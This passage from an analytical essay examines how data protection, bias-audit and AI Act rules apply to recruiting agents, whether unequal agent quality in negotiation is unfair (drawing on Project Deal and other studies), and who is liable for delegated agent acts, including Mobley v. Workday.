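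How much the decision affects the person also matters. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a decision with a significant effect, which fits Elena's case well. Ben never applied for anything and lost only the chance to hear about a job. The guidelines of the European data protection authorities treat denying someone an employment opportunity as significant, but most targeted advertising as not significant. An unsolicited message about a vacancy is partly an employment opportunity and partly targeted advertising.

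### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to this part of the law took effect on 5 February 2026, lets an organisation make solely automated decisions with significant effects on almost any lawful basis. As safeguards, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

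Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin. If an agent infers a candidate's religion and acts on it, the firm can therefore become subject to the strict rule instead of the permissive one without anyone at the firm choosing that.

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines a decision broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. Applying a simple rule that a person has already set doesn't count. For example, if an employer automatically filters out applicants who answer "no" when asked if they have the right to work in the UK, the ICO doesn't consider this a decision by the system.

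This exception will probably cover less of what an agent does than it first seems to. An agent told to "skip anyone without the certificate" has to work out what "in progress" means on Elena's profile, which takes some evaluation even though the instruction sounds like a fixed rule. If the agent starts filtering by commuting distance halfway through a run, no person set that rule.

In March 2026, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers who use automated hiring tools "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". The ICO had contacted 37 employers, most of whom thought that their tools only supported human decisions, but it judged that 16 of them (43%) were probably making automated ones. This isn't an estimate for British employers in general, because the ICO picked employers that seemed likely to use these tools. The employers also took part voluntarily, and the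 ICO did not audit them.

The employers' mistake was mostly about the people they rejected. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button each time, the ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. A hiring process can therefore include solely automated rejections even when a person decides who gets the job.

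The same would happen if a recruiter at the accounting firm approved the agent's list of 40 before it wrote to anyone. The recruiter would have considered those 40 people but not Ben. The ICO expects someone to consider every candidate and doesn't accept spot checks. At two minutes a profile, the other 160 would take more than five hours, which is the work the firm wanted the agent to do. The firm's alternative is to accept that the agent makes the decision, tell Ben about the decision and offer him a review.

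Human involvement must also come before the firm applies the decision, while someone can still change it. This is easy to arrange for a rejection email, since the agent can wait for approval before sending it. It is much harder in Chloe's case, because there is no set moment when someone could approve the agent's failure to remind her. The agent hasn't reminded her today but might do so tomorrow, and the failure becomes final only when someone else takes the last interview slot.

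The ICO's draft guidance may change following the consultation that closed on 29 May 2026. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which cases involve meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant. They could use that power to say where an agent's decision lies.

### New York's "simplified output"

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. The law defines such a tool as a computational process that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" that is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to hire or promote.

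The city's rules add tags and rankings to the list of outputs. They treat an output as substantial assistance if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The definition fits predictive models well, as does the audit, which compares selection rates or scores between groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. The recruiting agent's ranking step would meet the definition if the agent used it on applicants. Even if nobody sees the ranking, it still replaces a recruiter's discretion.

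Some agents have no ranking step. An agent might read profiles one at a time, write to some people, chat with those who answer and book interviews with those who seem suitable. It would produce only messages and calendar entries. The city could argue that a booking amounts to a recommendation to interview someone, and an auditor could calculate booking rates. The vendor could argue that an action isn't an output of the kind the law lists. Oddly, the law then covers a tool that gives a human a score more clearly than one that leaves the human out, because only the first has to reduce its assessment to a simplified output.

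The audit and notice rules protect only people who have applied for a specific job in the format the employer requires. According to the city's published FAQ, scanning a resume bank and contacting potential candidates don't require an audit, so the rules don't protect Asha, Ben and Chloe. Elena might count as an applicant once she has answered the agent's questions about her certificate, but only if the accounting firm treats that conversation as an application. A firm might therefore avoid the audit and notice duties by having its agent chat with people instead of asking them to fill in a form.

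Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the definition, which makes the law hard to enforce. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that considers its tool out of scope does not have to publish anything, including that conclusion. Agents give employers more grounds to conclude that their tools are out of scope.

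### A listed purpose and a general agent

The EU's AI Act classifies whole systems, so it doesn't require anyone to identify which step is the decision. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the listed recruitment uses include targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Human involvement, such as a manager approving the results, doesn't change the classification.

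The European Commission interprets these terms in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test for employment is whether a system materially influences decisions, such as which candidates advance. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists the draft's examples of high-risk tools, one of which searches several platforms for candidates and builds shortlists for recruiters. The accounting firm's agent does something close to this before anybody has applied. The compliance company Enzai reads the draft as treating several agents working together towards a high-risk decision as one system, so a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by giving the search to one agent and the ranking to another.

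An agent sold for recruiting is therefore fairly easy to classify, but a general-purpose agent isn't. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider (the company that supplies it) intends, according to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Unlike a company that sells a model for scoring job applications, the provider of a general-purpose agent may have no particular use in mind. An office manager can turn the agent into a recruiting tool by typing "find us an accountant".

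If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's marketing promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) says this "may set a high bar", since many providers advertise general systems for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

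The provider can either accept the high-risk duties, which include risk management, technical documentation, logging and provision for human oversight, or clearly exclude recruitment in everything it publishes. If the accounting firm then uses the agent to recruit anyway, the firm may become the provider in law, because Article 25 of the Act transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A small firm would struggle to document the risks of a model it can only reach through a website. It isn't settled whether a typed request is enough to change a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

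The draft isn't binding, and the rules it interprets don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that date, amended the Act. The rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and only one had been published by October 2026. The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on the same classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

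### Four people and four rules

The table shows how each rule applies to the four people if the firm uses the same agent for offices in Paris, London and New York, the vendor sells the agent for recruiting, and nobody at the firm reviews what the agent does. A question mark means the answer is uncertain.

| Step | Limits on automated decisions (EU GDPR, Article 22) | Safeguards (UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D) | Bias audit and notice (Local Law 144) | High-risk duties (EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027) |
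| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not found (Asha) | Probably not (?) | Probably not (?) | No, she hasn't applied | Yes |
| Ranked low (Ben) | Yes if missing a message is a significant effect (?) | Probably yes (?) | No, he hasn't applied | Yes |
| Never followed up (Chloe) | Depends on whether an omission is a decision (?) | Depends on how the agent chose whom to remind (?) | No, she hasn't applied | Yes |
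| Not booked (Elena) | Yes | Yes | Only if her replies were an application (?) | Yes |

Chloe's entry for the UK depends on how the people to remind were chosen. If the firm had told the agent to remind the top 20, the agent would only be applying a rule set by a person. But that rule uses the agent's own ranking, which is an evaluation, so her claim would be about the ranking. If the agent chose whom to remind by judging who seemed keen, the choice itself involved an evaluation.

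The last column is the same in every row because the AI Act's duties apply to the system rather than to any particular step. This makes the Act the best fit for an agent, but it helps the four people less than the column suggests, because most of the duties are about how companies build, document and supervise the system. The firm must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but whether this duty applies still depends on what counts as a decision. The firm can't tell Asha anything because it doesn't know she exists.

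If a recruiter properly reviewed every candidate at every stage, the entries for the EU and UK GDPR would all become "no", but the last column would not change.

### Broad readings and small omissions

Courts could settle many of the uncertain cases by reading "decision" broadly, and *SCHUFA* suggests that they will if a narrow reading would leave people unprotected. In that case, the Court of Justice said that the term can include several acts that affect a person in different ways. If an agent's vendor argued that the agent only took a series of small steps, the argument would be much like SCHUFA's, which the Court rejected.

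Even if "decision" is read broadly, its effect must still be significant, and omissions may not meet that requirement. Suppose a reminder raises Chloe's chance of replying from 20% to 40%, and half of those who reply get an interview. Without the reminder, her chance of an interview is 10% instead of 20%. The firm can say that the omission made little difference, since she probably wouldn't have got an interview anyway. But if the agents of 20 employers all fail to remind her, she can expect two interviews instead of four. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, made the general point that many small decisions can have large effects together, and gave the example of prices that are always slightly higher for some groups.

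A court can consider together the steps that one firm's agent takes towards Chloe, but it can't easily do the same with the conduct of 20 separate employers. *SCHUFA* may offer a way around this where the employers all rely on one supplier's ranking, because the Court was willing to treat the supplier as making the decision. The problem is worse for the plumbers whom personal assistants pass over. No single errand affects a plumber much, and the assistants' users have no duties under the GDPR because it doesn't apply to what people do for purely household purposes. Only the companies that supply the assistants could be held responsible for the overall pattern.

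Treating every omission as a decision would have drawbacks too. The firm would have to tell 160 people that its agent had passed them over, in addition to giving them the usual notice that it holds their data, and then tell Chloe and others that the agent had not reminded them. Most recipients would ignore the notices, and the firm might come to treat them as a formality.

A more workable reading would treat the final result for each person as the decision, and every step leading to it as part of the reasons. Ben, Chloe and Elena would each have one decision to contest, which is that they got no interview. An honest answer to Chloe would have to mention the missing reminder. The firm would also know that it had to involve a person before the last slot was filled. This reading fits the ICO's definition of a decision as an outcome reached after analysis, but neither the ICO nor the Court of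 Justice has adopted it for agents.

It would not help Asha, because the firm holds no data about her and she doesn't know the search took place. Her protection has to come from discrimination law, which covers a firm's practices even when they involve no decision about her, and from someone checking the agent's search terms.

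## Is it unfair when some people have better agents than others?

The rules on automated decisions protect a candidate from the employer's agent, but they don't help her if her own agent negotiates badly. Suppose the accounting firm's agent bargains over salary with two equally qualified candidates and pushes both as hard as it can. One candidate's agent holds out for $62,000 and the other's settles for $59,000. The firm has treated them alike, yet one will earn $3,000 a year less because of the software she used.

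### An office market with real goods

The most direct evidence on how much an agent's quality matters comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace experiment run in December 2025. In the company's San Francisco office, 69 employees with $100 each to spend volunteered to let agents buy and sell their belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, and their answers shaped their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone.

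Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know about this difference. They actually exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

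Many items sold in more than one run, so Anthropic could compare the price of the same item under different agents. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price as a seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price as a buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
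| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the price effects were 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. One seller's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People made about five deals each, so a weaker agent would have cost someone around $13 in a week, not counting the deals it failed to make.

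The raw averages exaggerate the effect. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the buyer effect in the table, probably because the two groups of buyers bought different things. The estimates in the table also cover only completed sales, so if Opus was better at finding people who really wanted an item, part of its advantage came from searching rather than bargaining.

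### Whether people noticed

Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages don't show that every deal seemed fair, because deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions could also average about 4.

Participants also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

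The sample is too small to establish this. With 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus run could be from about 40% to 78%. If it were 61%, as in the sample, the experiment would have needed about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The stakes were also low. Someone may overlook $3 on a $12 item but would probably care about $3,000 on a salary.

But the survey showed participants the results of all four runs. An ordinary customer who sells a bike through one agent sees only the $38, and is even less likely to notice that another agent would have got $65.

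There are other reasons not to generalise from this experiment. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and at least one asked for an agent that would be nice to colleagues. Both models came from one developer. Nobody bargained for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people with Haiku did better or worse than they would have without an agent.

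Anthropic followed up with a book exchange across six offices, described in *Project Swap* (2026). After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about their users. Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

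### A better agent for which task?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property in simulated deals. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price and the buyer's agent had a budget. In the baseline deals, the relatively strong DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides. When they replaced the buyer's agent with one of three weaker models, the buyer paid between 1% and about 2% more, and when they replaced the seller's agent instead, the seller received 7% to 14% less.

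A loss of 14% on the price would take most of the profit from a seller with a 20% margin. The buyer's 2% would come to $400 a year if an agent negotiated $20,000 of a household's annual spending. These percentages are rough because they come from only 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, so the most expensive items dominate them. The models are also old.

Weaker agents sometimes made more serious mistakes than accepting a poor price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was more common when the budget was low, so it would mostly affect people who can't afford it. When the budget was generous, the problem was instead that agents often accepted an early offer without bargaining much.

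Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of the same model negotiated better, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a benchmark study, found no consistently strong link between size and performance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) helps explain why results differ. The study measured how pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba divided the gains from trade in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts.

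Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 38% of the gains from a GPT-5.2 seller and 52% from the weaker GPT-5-mini. Across companies, a model's strength was a poor predictor of how well it did. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies. But as a buyer, it got 59% from GPT-5.2 and 61% from Gemini-3-Pro, more than those two models got from each other. Someone who used Qwen3-Max for everything might do well when buying a car and badly when selling one.

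This complicates any plan to give everyone an equally capable agent, because equal scores on general tests don't guarantee equal deals. It is easier to keep cheap agents from accepting disastrous deals. The oldest and weakest models that Liang and Xu tested accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest.

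### The person who writes the instructions

People can also get different results from the same model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked participants to write instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that depended on the results.

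Everyone therefore had the same goal, but their results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating in person. According to Bronevetsky's notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation. Measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and consider it a possible new source of inequality.

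Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference, unlike Anthropic. Differences between the experiments may explain much of this disagreement. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people and fed their answers into a standard process, which probably reduced the effect of how well they could write instructions. Anthropic's main test of instructions also looked only at whether people had asked for aggressive bargaining, whereas Imas and colleagues had people write a whole strategy themselves. If this explanation is right, a good intake interview could reduce the inequality caused by differences in machine fluency, but not the inequality caused by differences in models.

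### Sellers who depend on the buyer's model

An agent's quirks also affect people who didn't choose it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose among eight products on a mock website. For fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold.

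Position on the page also mattered. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude preferred the two middle ones. Telling a model to ignore position had little effect. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose customers without changing anything.

Sellers can adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. A seller who can't afford such tools, or doesn't know which model most customers use, will lose sales to one who can.

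Similarly, if the order or wording of profiles affects how an employer's agent ranks job candidates, a candidate whose own agent has learned what the employer's agent ranks highly may place above someone equally qualified.

### When the gap follows a protected group

A group metric compares averages, so it can't detect inequality caused by better agents if those agents are spread evenly across groups. Suppose a better agent adds $2,000 to a candidate's salary, and half of men and half of women have one. The agents then raise average pay equally for men and women, but a candidate who has one earns $2,000 more than an equally qualified candidate who doesn't.

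The metrics become useful if access differs between groups. If a better agent adds d dollars and the shares of men and women who have one are q_m and q_w, unequal access produces an average pay gap of

(q_m − q_w) × d.

Suppose 60% of male candidates and 30% of female candidates have the better agent. Suppose also that the accounting firm's agent offers women $400 less than men who use the same kind of agent.

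| | Men | Women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share with the better agent | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Average salary with the better agent | $62,000 | $61,600 | $400 |
| Average salary with the weaker agent | $60,000 | $59,600 | $400 |
| Average salary overall | $61,200 | $60,200 | $1,000 |

Of the $1,000 gap, $600 comes from unequal access (0.3 × $2,000) and $400 from how the firm's agent treats women. A name swap could detect the $400 but not the $600. To separate the two, an auditor would need to know each candidate's sex, salary and agent. The firm may know the sex and salary, and the companies that supply the candidates' agents know who uses which agent, so neither could do the calculation alone.

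It is fair to blame the firm for the $400 gap. The firm did not choose the candidates' agents, but the $600 gap arises only because it negotiates salaries individually. If it paid everyone in the job $61,000, both gaps would disappear. A candidate might therefore argue that individual negotiation is a neutral practice with a disparate impact.

Equal access to the same model might not remove the gap. In the used-car experiment, gender helped to predict results even though the agents had no information about their users' gender. According to Bronevetsky's notes, the gender gap was the reverse of the one found when people negotiated in person, so agents may change which group loses. As with Maria's lower offer, comparing averages would reveal the gap, but swapping names would not.

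There is little public evidence on whether the quality of people's agents differs by sex, race or disability. Differences by income seem likely if better models cost more, but discrimination law mostly doesn't treat income as a protected attribute.

### An old inequality or a new one

Most societies accept that rich people can hire better lawyers and brokers, except in a few settings such as criminal trials. If that is fair, unequal agents may be fair too. Cheap agents may also narrow that gap in help. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants and brokers.

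There is some evidence that agents could help people who are weak negotiators. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that draws on 167 negotiation sessions at an elite business school, found that leading models negotiate about as well as MBA students. Someone who has never haggled could therefore have an agent that negotiates at that level for the price of a subscription. Agents may also make bargaining worthwhile where it wasn't before, and people who now accept the first offer have the most to gain. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make transactions much cheaper, and MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* gives examples such as negotiating a lease or comparing insurance policies.

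But the same change could create inequality where there is little today. A supermarket charges everyone the price on the shelf, regardless of how well they bargain. If agents make haggling almost effortless, sellers may replace fixed prices with negotiated ones, and the quality of someone's agent would then affect what they pay for groceries. The comparison with lawyers also understates how often this would happen, since most people rarely need a lawyer but buy things every day. Clients can ask about a lawyer's reputation, but users may never find out what a different agent would have achieved.

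Large companies may also benefit first. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers on a large scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). A small supplier that still bargains by email may need an agent to keep up.

Agents could limit the damage by showing restraint. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve their clients while also considering whether the result is fair. In Anthropic's book exchange, some cooperative agents accepted less-preferred books so that everyone would get one, while agents with ruthless instructions did slightly better for their users. Restraint therefore puts users at a disadvantage, and they might switch to more aggressive agents.

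*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment in which software that bid at random, but never at a loss, did nearly as well as human traders at getting goods to the people who valued them most. Most of the gains came from the rules of a well-designed auction rather than the bidders' skill. This result concerns total gains, not who gets them. Aldridge also warns that agents built on the same model may share errors, unlike random bidders.

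### What evidence would decide

Whether agents narrow or widen the gap depends on how much better a cheap agent is than no agent, and how much better the best agent is than a cheap one. The table illustrates this with made-up figures for savings on the price of a car.

| Situation | Savings of an ordinary buyer | Savings of a wealthy buyer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today, when only the wealthy buyer has a broker | $300 | $1,000 | $700 |
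| Cheap agents are almost as good as the best | $800 | $1,000 | $200 |
| The best agents are far ahead | $800 | $1,800 | $1,000 |
| Dealers also have strong agents | $100 | $900 | $800 |

In the third case, both buyers save more than they do today even though the gap between them grows, so people who care about equality and people who care about the worst-off may judge it differently. The fourth case is worse by either standard.

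Project Deal compared two agents but had no comparison group without an agent. Imas and colleagues included people who negotiated for themselves, but not people who would normally hire a broker or avoid bargaining. A better experiment would randomly assign people to negotiate alone, with a cheap agent or with the best one, for something important such as a car or a lease. It should include people who usually accept the first offer and let dealers use agents too.

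Researchers would also need to find out which agents people have, by income and by protected group, and then follow the same people over time. If a weaker agent costs someone $50 on each of 40 deals a year, they lose $2,000. If they are instead equally likely to gain or lose $50 on each deal, their total for the year will be within about $320 of zero roughly two times in three (50 × √40 ≈ 316). Only the first pattern produces a lasting disadvantage, and researchers can't distinguish the two patterns by studying single deals.

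An AI company could test whether users fail to notice the loss by showing a random half of them what other agents had obtained for similar items. If those users switched agents or gave better instructions, the problem would be mostly a lack of information, and disclosure could reduce it. If they saw the difference but couldn't afford a better agent, disclosure would not be enough.

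## Who answers for an act that was delegated to an agent?

A person who finds out that an agent treated them badly still has to work out whom to complain to. Several companies usually contribute to what an agent does, and possibly none of them intended the result.

Suppose the accounting firm's recruiter tells its agent to prefer people who are likely to stay in the job. Two candidates complain about the commute, and the agent saves their complaints in its memory. It then starts checking everyone's commute with a mapping tool. The tool is missing a new train line to Eastfield, a mostly Black district, so it overestimates the commute from there. The agent skips Grace, a well-qualified accountant who lives in Eastfield. The recruiter approves the 40 names on the agent's list without ever learning about Grace.

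| Party | Its part in what happened | Its defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the agent | Let one candidate's complaint affect decisions about others | It never saw the firm's instructions or Grace's profile |
| Supplier of the mapping tool | Left out the train line | It sells journey times and didn't know that anyone used them to choose staff |
| Deployer (the firm) | Gave the agent the job and access to the tool | It couldn't see how much the journey counted |
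| User (the recruiter) | Gave a vague instruction and approved the list | Grace wasn't on the list |

Each defence is at least partly true. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to find one who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands.

The law can settle part of the problem by making someone responsible. The ICO, for example, holds the organisation that uses an agent responsible for data protection. But the firm can't correct the map or redesign the agent's memory, so holding only the firm responsible may not prevent the same thing from happening to someone else. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed such chains of suppliers. In their view, the law already imposes duties, but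 it assigns them to roles, such as provider or deployer, that don't match how an agent's work is divided up.

### The supervisor who gets the blame

The firm may want to blame the recruiter, since she approved the list. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

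Jenkins and colleagues say that a supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for raising and correcting problems. The recruiter could remove names from the list, but she couldn't add someone she had never seen. She had the authority to tell the agent to ignore commuting, but didn't know the agent was considering it. She is responsible for her vague instruction, but approving the list did little to make her responsible for Grace's exclusion.

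To supervise the agent properly, she would need to see whom it had dropped and why, before it sent any messages. A list of rejections grouped by reason might have shown that 14 people had the same problem with their commute. Without that information, her approval mainly gives the firm someone to blame.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main US case on who answers for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday's software collects and screens job applications for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

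In this case, "agent" has its legal meaning of a representative, and the question is whether the company Workday is one. Its tools screen applicants and are not AI agents in the technical sense.

US discrimination law covers employers and defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as a legal agent if employers delegate a traditional part of their job to it, such as rejecting applicants. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) relies on earlier cases in which courts considered what an employer had delegated, not how the work was done. In one, a company that ran a pension scheme was liable for using life-expectancy tables that led to higher payments for men.

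Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor deliberately sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. The employers haven't discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Under the ruling, if an employer sorts its applicants by age in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's supplier isn't the employer's legal agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider whose service delivers the rejections isn't an agent either. Lin also had to assume at this stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she decided only that his case could continue.

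Mobley had argued that Workday was also an employment agency, which the law defines as a business that regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Lin dismissed this claim because screening people who have already applied is not the same as finding them.

### From one applicant to thousands

On 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley and four other applicants over 40 invite others to join an age-discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that there is only a "low bar" for allowing such a "collective", which people have to opt into. Workday objected that its tools' effects could vary between employers. According to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, the court was satisfied that the applicants had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort,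 rank or screen people. In July 2025, Lin added features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before, to the claim.

The decision of 22 June 2026, on claims under California's discrimination law, did more to separate the vendor's responsibility from the employers'. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday argued it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed and held that an agent answers directly for its own part in the hiring process. She also let applicants from other states use California law, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She struck out a new claim by an Asian American applicant and a theory about Workday's own hiring, but only because the applicants had added them without permission.

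In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether the federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The applicants also want to represent classes of potentially millions of people who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability.

Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses which features to switch on and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine its role job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the people who joined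 the collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

One of Workday's arguments is that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. To find out whether the tools made a difference, someone would have to compare how often each group was rejected with and without them.

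### Who has the records

The applicants have had difficulty getting the data for such a comparison. In May 2026, they asked the court to order Workday to hand over the results of its bias tests and its customers' data on applicants. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report that the court refused both requests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The data on applicants belonged to the customers, and Workday had no right to demand it from them. But when the applicants asked some of those customers for the data, the customers told them to get it from Workday.

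Workday now points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained doesn't include it. So each side of the supply chain can truthfully say that someone else has the missing information, and the people who need it may never get it. The court did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, and because Workday uses its own tools to hire, those reports may show what it knew about the tools' effects.

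The problem could be worse with an AI agent, because the records of a single run may be split among the vendor, the firm and each tool supplier. The firm would have to secure access to all of them by contract before anything goes wrong.

### Control and delegated discretion

Treating a software vendor as a legal agent raises a problem, because an agent must act subject to the principal's control. An employer usually can't inspect a vendor's scoring rules or watch them operate. Workday could therefore argue that it is an independent supplier.

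Chang argues that the employer still has enough control. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, a principal must have a right of control, but keeps that right even without using it. Someone can also be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgement, just as a client doesn't tell a lawyer how to reason. Workday's customers can reconfigure a feature, switch it off, audit its results, override a rejection or end the contract. In Chang's view, they have kept the right of control and delegated only the discretion to judge each applicant. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion".

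One objection is that a firm has similar powers over almost any supplier. It can change its email settings or cancel its subscription, but that doesn't make the email provider its agent. Chang needs a second test to distinguish agents from other suppliers, and looks at how much weight the software has in the decision. A database with no scores has none, while a tool that rejects people before any human sees them has a great deal. A tool that only makes recommendations falls in between, and its vendor is a legal agent if recruiters almost always follow them.

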